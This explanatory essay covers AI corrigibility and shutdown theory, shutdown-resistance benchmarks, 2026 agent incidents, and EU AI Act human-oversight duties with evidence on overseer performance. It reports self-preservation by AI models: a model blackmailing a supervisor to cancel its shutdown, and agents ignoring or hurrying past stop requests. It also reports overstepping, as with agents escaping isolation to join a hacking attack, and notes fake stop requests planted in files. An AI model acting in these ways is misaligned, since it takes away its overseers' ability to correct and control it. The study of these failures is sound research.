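The robot in the off-switch game reasons about its switch. A simpler system could learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without representing an off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If we ignore how long a trip takes, going outside then earns 0.5 on average. Because that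 is less than 0.6, the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes from outside.

Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation, and after every step they move that estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

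Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose it is close enough to 1 to ignore. Once the robot is outside, the best next action is to carry a box, worth 1. Q-learning uses that figure even when a person forces the robot to stop, so its estimate for going outside approaches 1 however often it rains. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles around 0.5 and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa removes the distortion. After an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

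These results hold in the long run and under certain conditions. People can't interrupt the robot every time while it is still learning, or it would never find out what the boxes outside are worth, but the chance of interruption can rise towards certainty. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so being very good at learning doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

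They leave open whether the same can be done for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't need a table of values. Developers mostly use relatives of those methods when they train language models with rewards. The theorems concern what a system learns from past interruptions. A released model whose weights no longer change learns nothing lasting from an interruption, but it can still read a message about a coming shutdown and plan around it.

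### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) also requires the system to avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, to tend to repair its safety measures or report that they have broken, and to preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

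They doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough to make a system accept correction. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. It may be very unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study people's reactions to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that it should maximise inner satisfaction. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this only because its designers made it uncertain about what the human actually wants.

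Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception, since the system would then have a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalties didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element.

They concentrated on the smaller problem of a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, do nothing to prevent or cause the press, make sure that any systems it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its job. The obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward has to be exactly right.

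A hypothetical example shows why. A system expects 10 points from its task if nobody presses the button, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will. It can give up 1 point to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make pressing unlikely | Make pressing likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

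If the system gets 4 points when the button is pressed, it tries to prevent the press, and if it gets 16, it tries to cause one, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. It leaves the button alone only when the figure is near 10, and the right figure changes whenever the score it expects if the button isn't pressed changes.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested making an AI indifferent to its own destruction. In his scenario, someone keeps a finger on a detonator in case the AI turns against people. Soares and colleagues examined a formula of this type, which automatically adjusts the shutdown reward so that pressing the button never leaves the system better or worse off. The formula removes the simple incentives in the table, but it makes the system plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two new problems.

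If the system writes software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't sacrifice even a tiny amount of value to make them obey the button. The system also has a reason to press the button after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 for tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the plan is worth 10 under the formula. A fund manager does something similar by closing the funds that lose money and advertising the average return of the rest.

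Shutdown is also hard to define. If the system is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby. Making the site safe could take days, and part of the system would have to stay on during that time.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the system's final goal. If such a system got access to its own off button, it would press it, so an escape from human control would end in a shutdown. It would also have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, as Soares and colleagues warned. The proposal's defenders think this problem isn't so serious. Their view seems plausible for a system that can reach the button, but less so for one that has to frighten somebody into pressing it.

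### Thornley's theorems and the replies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tried to show that the difficulty extends beyond one faulty formula. His 2024 paper *The Shutdown Problem* considers agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, or make it more or less likely to be pressed. He assumes that an agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, and that it cares about results but not about whether it has tampered with the button. It follows that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects afterwards.

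People want agents that can tell better options from worse ones and will accept a loss now for a benefit later. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that these qualities also strengthen an agent's incentive to manipulate the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but questions what it shows about catastrophe. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it, but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't regard obeying and disobeying as equally good ways to reach the same result. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a similar idea in a model where people send a shutdown instruction along with their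 preferences and the robot aims to satisfy those preferences.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't show that AI systems would cause a catastrophe and refuse to stop. But his reply depends on an agent that cares what people want, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether training reliably produces one. His dog comes from thousands of years of breeding for cooperation with humans.

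Another theorem, from Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), concerns an agent that has learned a set of rewards that fits its training perfectly and then meets a situation unlike anything in training. If a set of rewards favours shutting down there, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a set that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient enough. If all the sets that fit the training are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one half, and it falls as the number of such states grows.

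Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes isn't as likely as not to steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Modern systems also generalise from what they have learned, though imperfectly. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues on related grounds, arguing that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible variations of its values would favour. This is a good objection to reading the theorems as forecasts. They are better read as warnings that good behaviour in training doesn't logically guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

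Thornley's own remedy is an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It wants to do its work well for however long it runs, but has no preference about how long that is. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents towards this in small grid-shaped worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. They measured how evenly an agent spread its choices across possible lengths:

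neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses both equally often scores 1, and an agent that always chooses the longer one scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they ended up with.

Thorstad argues that this safety makes an agent much less useful. Suppose an agent could collect 1 coin in a short run or 9 in a long one. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 9. The neutral agent chooses at random and gets 5 on average, and the gap can be as large as you like. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday idea. How much usefulness is lost probably depends on who is supposed to decide how long the agent works. An office assistant with no preference about its working hours loses little, because its employer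 can set them. A space probe that has to keep itself running between messages from Earth would lose a great deal.

### Ordering real models to stop

In early experiments, some real models tried to avoid being shut down. In a test with fictional emails, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on answering in 88% to 95% of runs.

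Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. Thorstad recounts that when the user told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. Much of the original behaviour therefore looks like the models giving too much weight to the first instruction. That is still a problem, because people don't always word their orders carefully in an emergency.

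The largest recent test covers newer models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents working on software, then recorded what the model did next. They used 50 tasks each from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with AI. With six kinds of request, ten points of interruption and seven models, this came to 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their authorised operator.

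The agents usually stopped when asked. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, an average of about 2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three benchmarks, while the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Even at 0.3%, a company that sent a million requests to stop would see 3,000 failures, though many of them might only be agents finishing code that nobody needed any more.

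Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, and 61% of the failures on SWE-chat happened this way. Others took the request as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3, when told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of a task, and more of the responses claimed that the work was nearly finished. This resembles the behaviour of the confident robot in the off-switch game, which expects to gain little from letting someone interrupt. The comparison is limited, because on Terminal-Bench failures became rarer towards the end.

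Obeying everyone would not be a solution, because a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23% and Qwen's to 47.5%. But when they hid a fake request to stop in a file or database that the agent was reading, Fable 5 stopped in 1 of 32 cases and Qwen in none, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26. Corrigibility requires deciding who may correct the system and giving it a reliable way to recognise them.

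The tests have important gaps, which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would get a perfect score. The models were pursuing goals that someone had just given them, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would act on a harmful goal it had picked up in training. A model could also answer "stop" without having to show that it had shut down.

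Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models judged how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations, and rated the benchmark transcripts at about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to records of genuine use. SWE-chat is therefore the best guide here to ordinary software work, although the judges' ratings may differ from what the tested models would have recognised. Four of the seven models had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 tests each.

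People can shut down a program on their own computer whether or not it complies. Compliance matters more when an agent works across many machines, or when cutting the power would do damage, as on the construction site.

### When nobody has given the order to stop

The most serious events of 2026 mostly involved AI systems going beyond their assigned work, which an agent can do without refusing an order. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. It reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had been exchanging messages during a test of their hacking abilities, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It later paused some of the training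 of its latest models for two weeks.

OpenAI traced the attack a week after it had ended, so the incident was closer to Wiener's bottle factory than to the off-switch game. It doesn't show how often such incidents happen in ordinary use, because most users don't set hundreds of agents to work on hacking problems.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs with safeguards off. The actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Testing without safeguards shows what a model tends to do when nothing blocks it, which is useful to anyone who worries that safeguards may fail. The 8% figure does not measure how often the product misbehaves for customers, who normally get the model with its safeguards on. Ordinary use could still produce failures that the 122 runs missed, because there is so much more of it.

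Developers say they train models to accept oversight. Anthropic says this of Claude, and Fable 5's results in the shutdown tests are consistent with that claim but don't show that the training caused them. GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed nearly every authenticated request to stop, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from the same company.

In September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This counts against the model and, to some extent, in favour of OpenAI, which found the problem before release. Outsiders can't tell from the news report how often the model failed or how serious the failures were. OpenAI could shelve the model because it still had the only copies. Nobody can withdraw Qwen 3.8 27B, the model that most often ignored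 requests to stop, because its developer has already published the weights.

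## The legal duty of human oversight, and whether people can fulfil it

Even if an AI system stops whenever someone tells it to, someone still has to notice that it should stop. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU will have to design them so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use these systems will have to appoint people to do so.

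A system is high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. Examples in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. AI built into products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. The Act exempts some uses and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It calls a system's developer the "provider" and the organisation using it the "deployer".

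### What overseers must be able to do

Suppose a bank uses a system that recommends which loans to grant, and appoints a loan officer to oversee it. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that she can understand what it does well and badly, and notice when it behaves strangely. She must be able to interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 means that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying or ranks above 80% of applicants. She must also be able to ignore or reverse any recommendation, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to then stop "in a safe state", which is easier for a loan system than for a surgical robot.

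Article 14 also mentions automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency. That is a modest requirement, since people who are aware of a bias don't necessarily overcome it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the division of responsibility for reducing this bias as asymmetric. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the bank decides how many applications the officer must get through in a morning.

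When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the deployer also may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept 30% of false matches, and they err independently, only 9% get past both. The second person adds little if the same blurry photograph misleads them both. National or EU law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, though a false match arguably does the most damage in these areas.

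The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An officer who needs her manager's signature to overrule the system doesn't have that authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the July 2026 text, in which the duty to choose and support overseers has the same wording.

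*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that overseers are supposed to override decisions when necessary. But neither article specifies what share of errors they must catch or how many cases one person may oversee. A bank could appoint a trained officer with full authority, give her a working stop button, and appear to comply even if she misses most of the system's mistakes. Article 14 does require that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a court might decide that her oversight is not enough.

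### Systems that go on learning

Suppose the bank's system keeps learning from the loans it has made. In one town, 90% of borrowers would repay, but three of the first ten happen to default, so the system estimates a repayment rate of 70%. The bank lends only where the estimate is above 80%, so it stops lending there. The system then gets no more repayment records from the town, and its estimate stays at 70% permanently. About one in fourteen such towns would have a start at least this bad by chance.

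The loan officer could check every refusal and find that each one fits the data. To discover the mistake, the bank would have to lend to a few people the system rejects, and accept some losses.

The Act calls this a feedback loop, because the system's output affects what it learns from next. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of biased feedback loops or reduce it "as far as possible". That wording does not specify how many risky loans the bank would have to make. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness requirements, including this one.

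Learning also complicates approval. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. In most of the listed fields outside biometrics, the provider carries out this assessment itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may require one. If every learned change counted as substantial, the bank might need a new assessment after each loan.

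The European Commission's *Article 43*, in the version before the 2026 amendments, makes an exception for changes the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. It isn't obvious what this covers. Samuel could have documented in advance that his checkers program would adjust the weights of certain features, but not which weights it would arrive at. If the exception covers only results the provider can list, it hardly applies to learning, but if it covers anything a documented procedure might produce, a system could change beyond recognition without anyone reassessing it.

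A provider could avoid both extremes by fixing limits. It might promise, for instance, that the system will wrongly refuse no more than 3% of applicants in a standard test, and that the system will return to its last approved version if it exceeds that limit. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, lawyers are still unsure how the rules apply to medical devices that keep learning. The question is less pressing for most large models, whose weights stay fixed until the developer releases an update.

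### The postponement

No company has to fulfil these duties yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed fields and a year later for AI in regulated products. In June 2026 the European Parliament (2026) adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act to delay them, and at the end of July Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed that it was in force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to countries being slow to set up national authorities.

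So there is no record of how well the duty works. The evidence comes from people who have done similar work in experiments, government offices and companies.

### Meaningful human control

Such evidence is easier to judge against a standard for what oversight should achieve. One such standard, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners asked for it because they wanted to rule out a soldier who merely presses a button whenever a light comes on.

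The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its actions trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

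The loan officer may satisfy neither condition. If she approves 300 recommendations a day, she has about 90 seconds for each, and she may have no idea why the system made them. If the system would keep refusing people from the unlucky town however reliable they are, it isn't tracking the bank's reasons for lending either. A lift door satisfies both conditions without anyone approving each movement. It reopens when someone is standing in the way, which is why people want it to reopen, and an engineer understands how it works. Having someone watch a system is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

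The standard requires more of the system than Article 14 does, because it covers what the system responds to as well as what the overseer can do. But it doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. The bank wants a profit and the applicant wants fair treatment, so a system could follow the bank's reasons perfectly and still treat the applicant badly. Tracing is also much harder with a network of several billion weights than with a lift.

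### An overseer who adds errors

An overseer can make a system's decisions worse, because she doesn't always know when to leave them alone.

Suppose the bank's system gets 5% of its decisions wrong. The loan officer reviews all of them. She catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions. The final error rate is

0.05 × (1 − 0.30) + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.035 + 0.019 = 5.4%

In 10,000 applications, the system makes 500 mistakes. The officer corrects 150 of them and introduces 190 new ones, so the bank makes 40 more mistakes than it would without her review. She is 15 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one, but she still adds mistakes overall because the system makes 19 times as many right decisions as wrong ones.

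If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and w the share of correct decisions she wrongly overrides, she reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Here she would have to catch more than 38% of the errors, or wrongly override fewer than about 1.6% of the correct decisions. Whether the same officer helps also depends on how good the system is:

| Error rate of the system alone | Error rate with the officer |
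|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 2.7% |

She is very useful with the worst system, but she nearly triples the errors of the best one. In reality she would probably also get worse at spotting errors as they became rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for certain objects in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

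Errors often differ in how much harm they do, and a simple count ignores this. If each mistake the officer catches would have made somebody lose their home, and each one she introduces causes a week's delay, then catching 150 is well worth introducing 190. So the arithmetic doesn't prove that the bank should get rid of her. But the bank can't know whether it is better off with her unless it knows how often she is right when she overrules the system.

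### When people check machines

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies made matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms. An agency that would otherwise hesitate to buy a doubtful system may buy it because an official will check the results. Green wanted agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to seek public approval, before adopting it.

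Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to fall short of the better one when making decisions, and had better results when creating something, such as a text. Adding the AI improved results when people were better at the task, and adding people worsened them when the AI was better, much as in the table above.

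These results are only limited evidence against human oversight. People with AI usually did better than people without it, so a bank that gives its officers an AI adviser may well improve its lending, though it might improve it more by letting the AI decide alone. Most of the experiments also tested people who received advice, rather than trained staff with the power to stop a system, and they used AI from before mid-2023.

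Newer AI can mislead trained people too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The experiment was small, and the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But the doctors showed automation bias despite having the kind of training that Article 26 calls for.

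### Choosing applicants with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers prevent discrimination. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and also played a game in which they borrowed money, tripled it, and decided how much to pay back.

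The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out both factors.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. Of these professionals, 460 chose without advice, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

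People who chose on their own favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair model no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. Those with the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. They followed its discriminatory advice as readily as others followed the fair model's advice, so the warning seems to have had little effect.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Both descriptions seem partly right. These overseers ignored the machine often enough to lose money, but followed it often enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men, because small influences in the same direction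 add up over thousands of choices.

The results are also a problem for anyone who would judge oversight by accuracy alone. The generic models predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the fair ones, so an overseer who reversed a discriminatory recommendation could easily have introduced an error.

The experiment's task, adding up numbers, is a poor stand-in for a job, and the professionals earned only about €5 on average. They might be more careful with real applicants, but interviews and workshops with 13 of them give little reason to expect it. They put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and saw their role as representing their employer. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

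*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Centre's policy team, the EU Policy Lab, concludes that individual oversight isn't enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends fairer systems, training, clear rules on overriding, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases. So the Commission's own researchers doubt that the duty in Article 14 will protect people from discrimination without substantial other changes.

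### Reviewing more code than anyone can read

People in experiments usually have time to look at each case, but at work the cases may arrive faster than anyone can check them. This is an everyday example of Wiener's worry about speed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. Programmers there submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague can read and comment on before it becomes part of the product. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

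The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times. Human review became rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. People commented on more requests in total, up from 39 to about 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, and handled most of the extra work by approving requests without comment.

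He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. Developers undid more changes than before, but the total number of changes grew faster, so the share they undid fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught the bad code that people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much. Damage may also take longer than two weeks to appear, and these measures would miss security holes and code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

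This was one company, which gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and let developers choose when to start using them. The AI Act doesn't treat ordinary business software as high-risk, so no law required anyone to read the code. But a bank under pressure to process more loans would face the same temptation. It could keep an officer in charge of every decision and let her spend 20 seconds on each, and its records would still show that a human had approved them all.

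### Other reasons to want a person there

Someone could accept all this evidence and still want human oversight, because it has purposes besides catching errors. Corrêa, in *Better together*, finds several claims in the literature about how oversight supports fairness. One is that it reduces bias and error, which the experiments put in doubt. Another is that assigning the task to a person makes that person accountable. This works only if she has real influence over the outcome; otherwise she may be there mostly to take the blame.

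Oversight also gives people somebody to appeal to. Suppose the bank's system refuses a woman a loan because it has confused her records with her sister's. The loan officer who looks at the same records will probably refuse her too. But if she can come in and explain, the officer learns something that wasn't in the records. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study similarly saw their value in being able to judge an applicant's particular situation.

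Appeals can also improve the arithmetic. Take the same 10,000 applications, with 500 wrong decisions. Suppose that 60% of the people whom the system got wrong appeal, along with 4% of the rest. That makes 300 justified appeals and 380 unjustified ones. If the officer gets 90% of the appeals right because she hears new evidence, she corrects 270 errors and introduces 38:

(500 − 270 + 38) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2.7%

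This halves the error rate, and she hears 680 cases instead of reviewing 10,000. The 60% is an optimistic assumption, though, because people don't appeal against mistakes in their favour, and many who deserve a better decision don't know it or don't have the time to appeal.

Others object that letting a machine decide someone's fate violates that person's dignity if no human has considered them. EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The objection has some force when a decision could ruin a person's life. But it supports a hearing before someone who can change the outcome, and an overseer who signs off after 20 seconds hardly treats anyone with more dignity than a machine does. Some people would also prefer the more accurate machine, and it would be odd to override their wishes for the sake of their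 dignity.

### Designing oversight that works

Most of the evidence that overseers perform poorly concerns people who check decisions one at a time, often with no more information than the machine has. It is much less relevant to the power in Article 26 to suspend a whole system. A loan officer who can't tell which refusals are wrong might still notice that the bank has stopped lending to an entire town, and a single correct judgment of that kind would be enough reason to suspend the system.

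Designers can also direct people's attention where it is most useful. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system rated the risk on each scan. One radiologist, instead of the usual two, read the low-risk scans, and two still read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that, among about 106,000 women, this method found 29% more cancers than ordinary screening and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial shows that radiologists working with AI can do better than radiologists working without it, and in less time, but it didn't include a group that only the AI examined, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on the AI's performance.

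The bank could first test how good its overseer is. It could slip 200 applications with known mistakes into her ordinary work, as long as somebody corrects them before any customer gets a letter. If she catches 60, her true detection rate is probably between about 24% and 36%. The bank would also need to check a sample of her overrides to see how many were wrong. It could then use both figures to decide whether she should review every loan, hear only the appeals, or spend her time looking for patterns like the missing town.

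## Who is responsible for what a learning machine does

An overseer who misses most of a system's mistakes may still get the blame for them. Whether that is fair depends on what makes anyone responsible for behaviour that a machine learned and nobody programmed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that in some cases nobody is responsible.

### Harms with nobody to blame

His argument runs roughly as follows:

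1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The people who make and operate learning machines can't predict or control everything those machines do.
3. So when a learning machine does harm that they couldn't predict or control, they aren't to blame for it, and neither is anyone else.

Matthias thought that an ordinary machine's operating manual determines who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so whoever switches it on takes over control from the manufacturer, and responsibility with it. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. A machine that keeps changing its own behaviour can't have a manual like that.

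One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer points out that the lift has altered its own settings since it left the factory. The building's owner only switched it on. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer must deliberately permit some.

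Harms for which nobody is to blame are not new. If a rover on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm while a technician on Earth is steering it with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. Matthias worried that learning machines would make such cases common, and that people would respond by blaming somebody unfairly. He didn't think people could realistically give up the machines, because fixed programs can't do some of the work people now want done.

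### Where the argument might fail

The premise about prediction is the easiest to attack. Matthias considered the reply that manufacturers at least know how often their machines go wrong, and he dismissed it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. Suppose a company has installed 10,000 learning lifts, each lift makes 1,000 trips a day, and one trip in 5 million strands somebody for half an hour. The company can expect two strandings a day, though it doesn't know which passengers will be stranded, just as a firework maker doesn't know which customers will burn their hands. If the company left out a cheap override button that would have solved the problem, the stranded passengers can blame the company.

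Some people conclude that the blame lies in releasing an unpredictable machine. The company had full control over whether to sell the lift, even though it couldn't control what the lift learned. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson makes the related argument that a responsibility gap would result from human choices about a technology and not from its complexity. Matthias accepted in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he called that a different point.

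This is a different point, because someone can be right to release a machine that later does harm. Matthias also discusses a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Using the system may be the right decision if the clinic has nothing better, but a healthy patient who spends a terrible month believing he has cancer still has nobody to blame. So the reply closes the responsibility gap only where the release was careless. That is probably a large share of the cases, since companies in a hurry are often careless.

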